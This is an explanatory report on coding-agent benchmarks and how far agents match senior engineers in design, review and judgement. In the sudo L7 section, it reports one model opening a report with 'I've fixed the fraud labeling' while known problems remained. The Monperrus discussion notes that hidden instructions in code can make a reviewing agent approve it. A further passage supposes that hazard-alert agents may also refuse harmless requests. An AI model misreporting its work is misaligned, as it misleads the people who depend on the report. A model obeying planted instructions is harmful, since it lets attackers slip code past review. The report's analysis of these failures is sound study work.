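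The agents may have seen the original programs during training. However, they rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they had memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results.

In MirrorCode, the agent has to design the structure of the entire program rather than just fill in a missing function, but nobody grades that structure. The agent can also settle any doubt about what the program should do by running the original, which Epoch AI describes as part of a "precise specification". Developers have the same advantage in some real projects, such as moving an old system to a new programming language without changing what it does, but the shop with the slow orders page had no finished version to copy.

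### Beating published research code

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, ask agents for something better than what already exists. For all but one of their 48 tasks, they took the code that researchers had released with a paper, deleted the part that was the paper's contribution and left everything around it in place. The agent has five hours to write a replacement. Whenever it submits an attempt, it gets back a score on a set of practice workloads. At the end it picks one attempt, which has to beat the original code on every measure and every hidden workload. (For some measures, "beating" the original means staying within a narrow margin of it.)

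Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. Every agent failed on the same 16 tasks. The agents tried each task only once, so another round could change their order. Still, these are high scores for a benchmark that uses researchers' own published code as its standard.

Some of the solutions were also inventive. In one task, people look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one they want, and the agent has to make the exchange smaller and faster. The server's replies carried many values, but the client needed only one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the values with two checksums, a technique from disk storage. No other passing run cut the size of a lookup nearly as much. Mang and colleagues discovered this only by reading the code. A pass counts the same however large the improvement, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly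 higher with a far smaller saving.

A benchmark score can leave out trade-offs between designs, as it did in a task where agents had to redesign a network circuit that decides which packet to send next. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the fastest circuit by moving its counters out of memory and into registers, which are quicker to reach but take up more of the chip. On the largest test, its circuit used more of the chip's logic than any other that passed, and the design does not scale to the sizes the original could handle. Gemini 4 Argon found a smaller improvement in speed that kept the circuit about the same size as before. Opus ranked first because the score did not count size. An engineer choosing between the two would want to know how much room the chip has and how large the queue may become. Because the task rewarded speed, the result does not show that Opus would have chosen badly if told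 to consider size.

The strict pass rule can also make agents look worse than they are. On a task to speed up video generation, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation. It failed because the image quality of two clips fell outside the permitted range. Most runs that scored higher overall than the original still failed on some measure or workload. Whether they should have failed depends on the use. A company might accept two slightly worse clips, unless it had promised customers that this would never happen.

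### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts tasks of different sizes on a single scale by measuring how long they take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

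For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Suppose that h is eight hours and β is 1. The agent then succeeds at two-thirds of four-hour tasks and one-third of 16-hour tasks. To find tasks at which it succeeds 80% of the time, one has to go down to two hours. A company that needs dependable work should therefore pay more attention to the shorter, 80% horizon.

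*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long, and that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is down to 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon.

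The exact length is uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that its choice of tasks alone could often put the figure off by a factor of two in either direction, so 40 hours could be anything from 20 to 80. It then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When it introduced that set, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The November update adds much longer tasks.

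The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method may understate the models' abilities.

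However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, so the early part of the trend is a poor guide to how much models improved.

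The horizon's relevance to senior engineers depends mainly on the tasks used to measure it. Up to the November update, these were mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. They were self-contained and well specified, and a program could check whether they had been completed. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a "week" of work is a week for a recent hire or a freelancer. An engineer who has maintained the same system for years might need a day or two. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

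Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. It also mentions that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no correlation with a model's chance of completing it. If price is a fair guide to the hours a job takes, then on some sets of software tasks, the time a human needs does not predict whether AI will succeed.

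### When someone else has chosen the goal

In all these benchmarks, someone set the goal before the agent started, and automated tests could check whether the agent had reached it. Project maintainers had already accepted the change, a finished program already existed, or a researcher had already worked out which part of a system was worth improving and how to measure the improvement. The results are strong evidence that agents can complete large, clearly defined pieces of work, including some that require original technical ideas, but weak evidence about whether agents can choose the goal, because the benchmarks never required them to.

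If the shop's engineer had written a ticket to make the accounts export read from a spare copy of the database, a current agent could very probably have made the change. Most of the senior engineer's work was working out from "the orders page is slow" that this change was needed.

Success at execution may not carry over to choosing goals, because feedback on judgement is poor. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success. METR's November update included a task graded by people, in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is only one type of task,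 in AI research, but it suggests a gap in models' abilities that test-graded benchmarks would miss.

Automated grading also leaves out the cost of human review. An agent rebuilt gotree for $251, and thousands of existing tests could check the result at almost no cost. Most new software has no such tests until someone decides what it should do. If the rebuilt program were as long as the original, an engineer paid $100 an hour and reviewing 400 lines an hour would need 40 hours to read it once. That would cost $4,000, about 16 times what the agent cost.

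## Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers reject some code that passes every test because it breaks something the tests don't cover, ignores the project's conventions or would be hard for the next programmer to work with. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens to AI-written code.

### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 failures to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they were on only one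 of 27 issues.

The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards a version they could merge. They could not run the project's automated checks, but METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models because contributors normally have to supply some.

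METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

METR then measured the models against this 68% instead of against a perfect score:

adjusted acceptance = share accepted / 0.68.

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, the model would score 0.34/0.68, or 50%. A model whose work was accepted as often as the human changes would score 100%.

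After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The models passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, so the unadjusted gap implies that maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that pass, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

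The 68% acceptance rate for human changes is uncertain because it rests on 47 reviews. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. But the gap would disappear only if the true rate were about 37%, far below that range. The adjustment may overstate the models' performance, because it treats every AI change that a maintainer accepted as good. If maintainers also accepted one in ten of the bad changes, a 34% acceptance rate would mean that about 41% of the attempts were good, not 50%. However, maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

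METR's evidence on the trend in this gap is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study gives little reason to think the gap is widening.

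Maintainers could reject a change for not properly fixing the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or not following the project's standards. The balance of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not properly fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly by passing tests that earlier models had failed, with changes whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models of the time.

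Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the code quality problems. But giving feedback takes a maintainer's time. Suppose that 100 changes pass the tests, a maintainer would merge 55 of them, and one round of comments fixes half of the rest. The project gets about 77 merged changes, but the maintainer has to do 145 reviews and explain what was wrong 45 times. If that maintainer is a senior engineer, the agent writes the code but gives the engineer more reviewing to do.

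### Turning a maintainer's standards into a grade

Having maintainers read every attempt is slow, and METR's models were out of date by the time it published. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a rubric, a list of expert-written criteria for grading an attempt. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that missed them, and an attempt that misses even one of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, if the blocking criteria carry 70% of the weight, an attempt that meets all of them and two-thirds of the others by weight scores 90%.

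Hidden tests check what the code does, the project's own tools check formatting, and a language model judges whether the code is readable and follows local conventions. The benchmark also includes some less usual checks:

- **Scope.** A change should touch only what it needs to. The grader can limit which files the agent changes, how many lines it adds and even which function it edits.
- **The agent's own tests.** The grader runs these on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes both before and after a repair cannot detect the bug. This is a minimum standard, since a test can also fail on the old code for an irrelevant reason, such as calling a function that did not exist yet.
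- **Different but valid solutions.** A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and structure that the agent chose. This avoids the naming fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

One task shows how strict the grading can be. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that puts "warning:" in front of a message and always prints it to the standard error stream, the usual channel for such messages, and then use it wherever the program prints a warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error stream.

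The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the attempt scores zero. In a real review, the maintainer might point out the same fault in one comment, and the agent might fix it in a few seconds. A zero on FrontierCode can therefore mean anything from code that does not work to code that is one small correction away from a merge.

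### From 13.4% to 45.5%

When Cognition released FrontierCode on 8 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, the hardest 50 tasks. It scored 34.3% on Main, the hardest 100, and 51.8% on all 150. These averages imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, so the headline figure depended heavily on which tasks Cognition included.

The Diamond score also went out of date the next day, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The new model scored 29.3% on the same subset, according to Digital Applied (2026), which took the figure from Anthropic's documentation.

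In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported a best score of 45.5%, for Claude Opus 5.5. This is more than triple the best score from less than five months earlier, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show that agents improved that much. The table shows how much scores depend on the benchmark's version and subset.

| Model | 1.0 Diamond | 1.0 Main | 1.1 Main | 2.0 |
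|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 46.3% | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 54.6% | 45.5% |

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a zero to any run in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by consulting a page that held the solution. Version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects, and its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Its tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, which would lower scores even if the agents' code stayed the same. An agent that meets each blocking criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a task with ten of them 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a task with 14 only 49%.

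Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns. The best Diamond score more than doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Across the two right-hand columns, harder tasks and stricter grading lowered some models' scores far more than others. Opus 5.5 lost 9 points, while Kimi K3 lost more than 26.

Cognition has a stake in these results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) advertises the company's SWE-2 model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored only 23.9%, behind five of the seven other models in Cognition's comparison, so the company does not seem to have tilted the newer benchmark in its own favour. A harder problem is that outsiders can't check the rubrics the way OpenAI's engineers checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified,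 because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

### Fixing the bug nobody mentioned

Many of the criteria in version 2.0 concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request does not state but that an agent could infer from the request and the existing code. In Cognition's example, a request describes a bug in one code path, and a thorough agent fixes it both there and in a sibling path that has the same bug.

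At the online shop, a ticket might report that cancelled orders still appear as active on the website. If the mobile app gets its orders from a separate function with the same mistake, an agent that fixes only the website has resolved the ticket as written. Its code may be tidy and its tests pass, but customers who use the app still see cancelled orders as active. This is an error rather than a matter of style, and tests written from the ticket would miss it.

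Thoroughness takes some engineering judgement, because the agent has to work out what the person who wrote the request would want. That judgement is limited, since the goal is clear and the agent can search the repository for evidence of what is missing. It is harder to decide whether the agent should also merge the two functions, which would remove the duplication but might exceed the scope of the change.

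FrontierCode's standard may be higher than the one human contributors face. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found subtle cases that the merged code handled badly. Lu and colleagues gave no score for human contributors on the original version either, so FrontierCode has no equivalent of METR's 68%. A score of 45.5% therefore does not show that agents are less than half as good as the people whose code these projects accept.

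### Could agents do the reviewing?

If human review is now the slow step, a company could remove it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can already take over most of it. He presents no new experiment. His case rests on earlier research and runs as follows:

1. Review is supposed to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing. Agents can do all of these more cheaply. They can read the whole project and its history, run the tests, and write an explanation of each change for anyone who wants one.
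2. People are not very good at finding defects in review. Researchers at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and seldom catch deep errors in logic.
3. People are worse still at reviewing AI-written code, which looks plausible and arrives in large amounts. They end up approving it because it looks right and the tests pass.
4. Agents increase the amount of code but not the number of hours people have to read it. A team that keeps mandatory human review will find that the queue cancels out the gain in speed.

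He concludes that an independent agent should review each change and call in a person only when it is unsure or the risk is high.

METR's results give him some support. Maintainers refused 32% of changes that their own projects had merged, so whether a change is accepted depends partly on who reviews it and when. FrontierCode also supports him. During an audit, one of Cognition's agents found a security flaw that human reviewers had missed in code a project had already merged.

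The same METR study also counts against Monperrus. Maintainers who didn't know who had written each change accepted the human changes nearly twice as often as the AI changes that had passed the tests, so they were noticing real differences that the tests had missed. They read the changes without running the project's automated checks. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they had more reason to be careful than a tired engineer with 30 changes in the queue. Monperrus may be right that such an engineer would approve nearly everything, but that would be as much an argument for giving reviewers more time or fewer changes as for replacing them.

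His main evidence of what agents can do is the kind that METR's study calls into question. He cites agents that resolve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but those scores are based on passing tests, and they measure how well agents write code, not how well they review it. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a benchmark for finding and fixing subtle bugs, suggests that a model can write code well without reviewing it well. Models that routinely scored above 90% on standard code-writing tests, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did much worse on VIBEPASS. Newer models have overtaken these and may have narrowed the difference.

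Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kind of mistake it tends to make. He suggests using specialised security models and panels of different models that must all approve a change before it goes in. A panel helps more when its members miss different faults. If three agents each miss 30% of serious faults independently, all three miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time, but if they all miss the same faults, the panel still misses 30%. An attacker can also hide instructions in the code that cause a reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus says there is no complete defence against this.

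FrontierCode uses a language model to judge code quality, so some automated review evidently works. But the model checks for things that a maintainer has already listed, after more than 40 hours of work on the task. This supports a division of labour in which senior engineers write down what matters in a project and agents enforce it on every change. Much of the engineers' effort could carry over from one change to the next, since a rule such as "send every line of a warning through the logging function" needs writing only once. It is harder to write rules for situations that nobody has met yet.

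Monperrus keeps people in charge of more than his title suggests: high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must answer, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. He answers the objection that agents may not understand a system's long-term design well enough by arguing that design documents and separate architecture reviews should protect that design. People would presumably still do much of that work.

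For everything else, his proposal would save a useful but limited amount of time. He cites a study at Google for the estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours reviewing code. If agents took over all of that review and nothing else changed, the same engineers could produce about 11% to 18% more. The saving would be larger in a team where agents have already multiplied the code to read, and smaller if people had to investigate many false alarms.

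### How much of the gap is style?

If every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to a merge counts as a success, METR's unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from changes that needed only a little more work. The rest came from changes with larger problems, though those problems were not all bugs, because a maintainer may also want to restructure code that works.

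FrontierCode's figures also suggest that polish is a small part of the problem. Fable 5 met every blocking criterion in 30.2% of its attempts at the Diamond tasks, and its score, which also counts the minor criteria, was 29.3%. Failures on blocking criteria lowered its score by about 70 points, and shortcomings in the minor criteria lowered it by less than one more. The blocking criteria cover both plain errors and requirements like the one for `LOG_WARNING`, which affects only future maintenance. So when agents' code is unacceptable, it is mostly because it fails requirements that maintainers consider essential, but neither source shows what share of those failures would make a program misbehave today.

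Like the test-graded benchmarks, both studies began with work that someone had already chosen, and both judged one change at a time. A project can deteriorate through many changes that each look acceptable, as Naur's compiler probably did over ten years.

A reviewer can also learn little from a finished patch about the reasoning behind it. The repair for the shop's slow orders page might be three lines that make the accounts export read from a spare copy of the database. A reviewer could confirm that the lines are correct, tidy and within scope, but would have to check the server's logs to know whether the export was slowing the page. An engineer who had guessed wrong about the cause could have submitted an equally clean patch.

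## Tests of design choices and of deciding what not to build

To tell whether an engineer found the cause of a problem or guessed it, a reviewer has to check what the engineer examined and reported, as well as the patch. Heiner and colleagues' benchmark, sudo L7, grades agents this way. A grader reads the record of everything the agent did, runs its code and checks its final report, so an attempt can fail even if the code works. Other researchers have published narrower tests of whether models choose well between designs and whether they leave correct code alone.

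### How sudo L7 grades judgement

Engineers at staff level or above wrote the 60 tasks for Surge AI, the company that built the benchmark. Each task combines a copy of a real repository with a request that leaves out constraints or goals, which the agent has to infer or ask about. A typical request is "We have a security audit coming up. Fix our password protection." Of the tasks, 38 use private production code from three companies and the other 22 use open-source projects. The right response may be a patch, a review, a rollout plan or an explanation of why the obvious change would make things worse. In ten tasks, the request is based on a false premise.

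The agent never sees the rubric. The 60 tasks have 1,287 criteria in total, with a median of 22 per task. About two-thirds cover the work the request needs, and a quarter cover plausible mistakes, such as breaking a neighbouring feature. The rest earn extra credit. The 374 most severe criteria are blocking, which means an attempt passes only if it fully meets every one that applies to its task.

Surge AI keeps the real criteria private, but Heiner and colleagues wrote an example criterion for the paper. In it, a company's partners send its server messages about events and resend any message that the server reports as failed. A user asks the agent to make the server always report success so that the resending stops. If the agent does this without keeping a copy of the failed messages, the company may lose them permanently. To meet the criterion, the agent has to find a way to keep the messages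 or warn the user about the loss.

Each criterion has at least one of eight tags, which Heiner and colleagues call dimensions. Some have several, so the counts below add up to more than 374.

| Dimension | What a good attempt does | Blocking criteria | Tasks with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Delivers code that works | 171 | 48 |
| Truthful reporting | Claims only what the agent did and checked | 66 | 48 |
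| Verification | Tests the result, including unusual cases | 58 | 37 |
| Engineering craft | Fits the existing system and is easy to maintain | 53 | 29 |
| Thought partnership | Questions bad assumptions and raises unstated risks | 51 | 32 |
| Communication | Explains decisions, trade-offs and limits | 35 | 24 |
| Persistence | Recovers from setbacks and seeks clarification | 22 | 16 |
| Practical judgement | Reuses what exists and avoids needless complexity | 14 | 7 |

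sudo L7 is a much better test of careful work on vague requests than of weighing one design against another. Of its 374 blocking criteria, 203 (54%) have no functional-correctness tag. Many of those concern diligence and honesty, which a company wants from a senior engineer but which differ from choosing what to build. Practical judgement, the dimension closest to that choice, has only 14 blocking criteria in seven tasks, although thought partnership partly overlaps with it. Of the 60 tasks, 53 are features or fixes, and only one is mainly about architecture.

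### A typo, a donation feature and a set of fraud labels

One task involves Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from text files. The user asks the agent for a one-line fix to a typo in a variable. But deploying the corrected file could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads incoming traffic across a company's servers. Terraform can change some settings on a running component, but to change others it has to destroy the component and create a new one. Until the replacement works, customers may not be able to reach the site.

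The grader checks whether the agent pointed this out before anyone deployed the change. If two agents submitted the same line and only one included the warning, only that one would pass, although no test of the code could distinguish them.

In a charitable-giving app, a user asked whether donors could split a donation among several organisations, provided the parts added up to what they had pledged. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for this, and 267 tests and four browser tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the code for this while working. If the company kept both versions, anyone who later changed how refunds work would have to change two systems. Heiner and colleagues say that a staff engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what the user needed.

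A person who expects to spend two weeks on a feature has a good reason to check first whether it already exists. Agents make building faster, which weakens that reason, so duplicate features could become more common, and the company would still have to maintain them.

Agents may overlook hazards and build too much for the same reason, if they accept requests without examining them. Alternatively, agents that look harder for hidden dangers may also start to see dangers in harmless requests, and so comply less often. Heiner and colleagues suggest comparing equally strong agents to see whether those that catch more hazards do worse on tasks that penalise needless caution. The answer matters for how easily developers can train judgement, but outsiders cannot yet run the comparison because the public leaderboard gives no results for individual tasks.

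Another user asked for trustworthy fraud labels in a model's training dataset. Opus 5.5 repaired more of the labelling than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet reported fixing only one real bug, and said that its new checks would reveal other faults and that some repairs were impossible without the actual data.

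That result makes sense even though the company would get better labels from Opus, because whoever reads the report has to decide whether the dataset is ready, and Opus's first sentence would lead them to use it too soon. The failure is probably the easiest of the three to correct, because Opus had already done the harder part of the work and only needed to describe it accurately.

### The scores and their margins of error

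Surge AI's leaderboard listed 19 models on 13 November 2026, each with three attempts at every task. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each passed a little under a third. None of the other 13 models passed more than 18.9%.

For a model that passes half its attempts, the 95% margin of error is

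1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of independent results. If all 180 attempts were independent, the margin would be 7.3 percentage points. But three attempts at the same task share its difficulty. If they always had the same outcome, they would contain no more information than one, so n would be 60 and the margin 12.7 points. The truth lies somewhere between the two. The order of the top three models therefore means little.

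The 20-point rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 exceeds even the cautious margin for a difference between two models, 17.3 points. Some of the rise may still come from how Surge AI made the tasks. Every author started from a leading model's failure, and Heiner and colleagues do not name those models. If they included Fable 5.1 or models much like it, the benchmark contains an unusual number of that generation's weak spots, and a newer model with different weak spots would have an advantage. This is unlikely to explain all 20 points, because the authors also ran several agents many times to check that each task was broadly difficult.

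The strict pass rule makes the agents look worse than their work on individual criteria does. Tasks have an average of about six blocking criteria. An agent that met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its attempts, which is close to Fable 5.2's score of 52%. Misses probably cluster in the same attempts, so Fable 5.2 could have met somewhat less than 90% of the criteria. Which figure is the better measure depends on how much harm a miss does. A company can tolerate a poorly explained trade-off, but it may lose a day's orders if nobody mentions the load balancer.

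Grading also adds noise. The grader is an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, but Heiner and colleagues compared three other models with human engineers. On 293 verdicts about individual criteria, each model agreed with a reference engineer 85% or 86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed 85% of the time. The agreement may be slightly inflated, because the engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own whenever all the models agreed.

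An 85% agreement rate is less reassuring when missing a single criterion fails the whole attempt. If one engineer judged that an attempt met all six of its blocking criteria, and a second engineer had an 85% chance of agreeing with each verdict, independent of the others, the second engineer would pass the attempt only 38% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since people should agree more readily about excellent work than borderline work, but even a flawless agent might score well below 100%.

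### Does a 52% pass rate mean agents fall short of staff engineers?

Heiner and colleagues conclude that coding agents "do not yet reliably act like staff engineers". Their cases support this in a limited sense, since agents that can build a working donation system still overlook things an experienced engineer would be expected to catch. The pass rate itself is much harder to use to compare agents with people.

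The tasks were chosen from areas where models fail, so they are not a representative sample of the requests an engineer receives. Suppose a company's engineers receive 1,000 requests, an agent handles 950 of them well, and a benchmark is built from the other 50. If the agent's successor passes half of those and still handles the 950, it scores 50% on the benchmark and 97.5% on the company's requests. But the 25 remaining failures could be the ones that do most of the damage, in which case the company still needs someone who can recognise them.

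There is also no human pass rate. The person who wrote each rubric knew, or had time to learn, where the trap was. A staff engineer who had never seen the repository might overlook the load balancer as well. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of human changes. If staff engineers passed the same share of attempts at sudo L7, Fable 5.2's pass rate would be 77% of theirs, and if they passed 50%, its rate would already be higher. Surge AI could measure the human pass rate by paying engineers from other companies to attempt the tasks under the same conditions.

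Those conditions are harder than a staff engineer's job in one respect, because nobody answers questions during an attempt. If a request is unclear, the agent can ask only in its final report, when the attempt is over. This does no harm in the donation task, where asking is the right response, but in other tasks an engineer would send a colleague a short message, get an answer and carry on.

*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that removes that restriction. It places agents in a simulated software company with 101 assignments, each with 26 simulated colleagues who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests of whether a change worked, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments, so giving agents colleagues does not by itself solve the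 problem. A large gap between the two figures is unsurprising, though, if finishing an assignment means passing all its tests. An agent that passed each of six tests 63% of the time, independently, would finish only 6% of assignments.

Surge AI also has a commercial interest. It sells training data to AI developers, and Heiner and colleagues mention that its researchers have used expert-written rubrics as rewards when training models. A benchmark showing that agents lack expert knowledge could help the company sell that data. An outside replication would therefore be useful, but the Terraform hazard is real regardless. Using an OpenAI model as the grader does not seem to have tilted the ranking towards OpenAI, since Anthropic's models took the top three places.

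Sudo L7 is evidence against the broadest claim, that agents can already do every part of a senior engineer's job. It is weaker evidence about whether a company could employ fewer senior engineers. An agent that properly handles half of a set of unusually treacherous requests could still save an engineer a lot of time, provided the engineer can tell which requests it handled properly. In the donation and fraud-label cases, neither the test results nor the first line of the report would have helped the engineer do that. A junior engineer supervising the same agent would find it even harder, because they might not know that a one-line change can take down a website.

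### Choosing between designs

Benchmarks devoted to design are mostly newer and less developed than those for writing code. SWE-Lancer, the 2025 benchmark of paid freelance jobs, was an early attempt to test design choices. It included managerial tasks, in which a model read several proposals for implementing a change and picked one. An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice of the engineering manager originally hired for the job.

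Choosing among proposals is closer to a senior engineer's work than writing a patch is, but other people had already decided that the change was worth making and had written the proposals. If three freelancers had each proposed a different cache for the shop's orders page, a model could have picked the best one and still missed the accounts export that was slowing the page down. The manager's choice is also an imperfect answer key, because nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

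Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,154 of them, covering eight areas of software architecture. The models did well overall but unevenly, with gaps in areas that matter in professional practice. Passing such a test requires knowing the general drawbacks of a cache, but choosing one for the shop's orders page also required facts about the shop's customers that the ticket left out.

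No single program can check whether a software architecture written by a model is right. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle and notes that, in earlier studies, experts still had to review the models' output and models often gave little evidence for their decisions. In *ArchBench*, Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) offer a shared platform to which researchers can add architecture tasks, because existing benchmarks overwhelmingly test whether code works.

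Models can be inconsistent even when they only have to explain an existing design. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* describes a benchmark that includes questions about how the parts of a real system fit together. Across the benchmark, models were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once in three attempts as to succeed in all three. An engineer who asks an agent only once about an unfamiliar system therefore has no sign of whether the answer is right.

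The most encouraging result for agents comes from Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), which consists of a single large job and, unlike sudo L7, has human scores. The job involves Proof, a collaborative document editor that kept crashing and duplicating documents. Its code kept several records of each document's contents, and database rows, repair routines and the live document could all overwrite one another. Fixing one crash at a time would have left that conflict in place. A good redesign makes one record authoritative, derives the others from it and deletes everything that could previously overwrite it.

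Every scored the redesigns out of 100. Up to 42 points were for making the system smaller and removing the old machinery, so the kind of duplication that Opus 5.5 produced in the donation app would lose points. Another 25 were for evidence that the new system was correct and preserved the lessons from earlier crashes. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. Every later reconstructed a breakdown of the scores from the available evidence, in which Fable 5 earned 37 of the 42 points for simplification and removal, and Opus 4.7 earned four.

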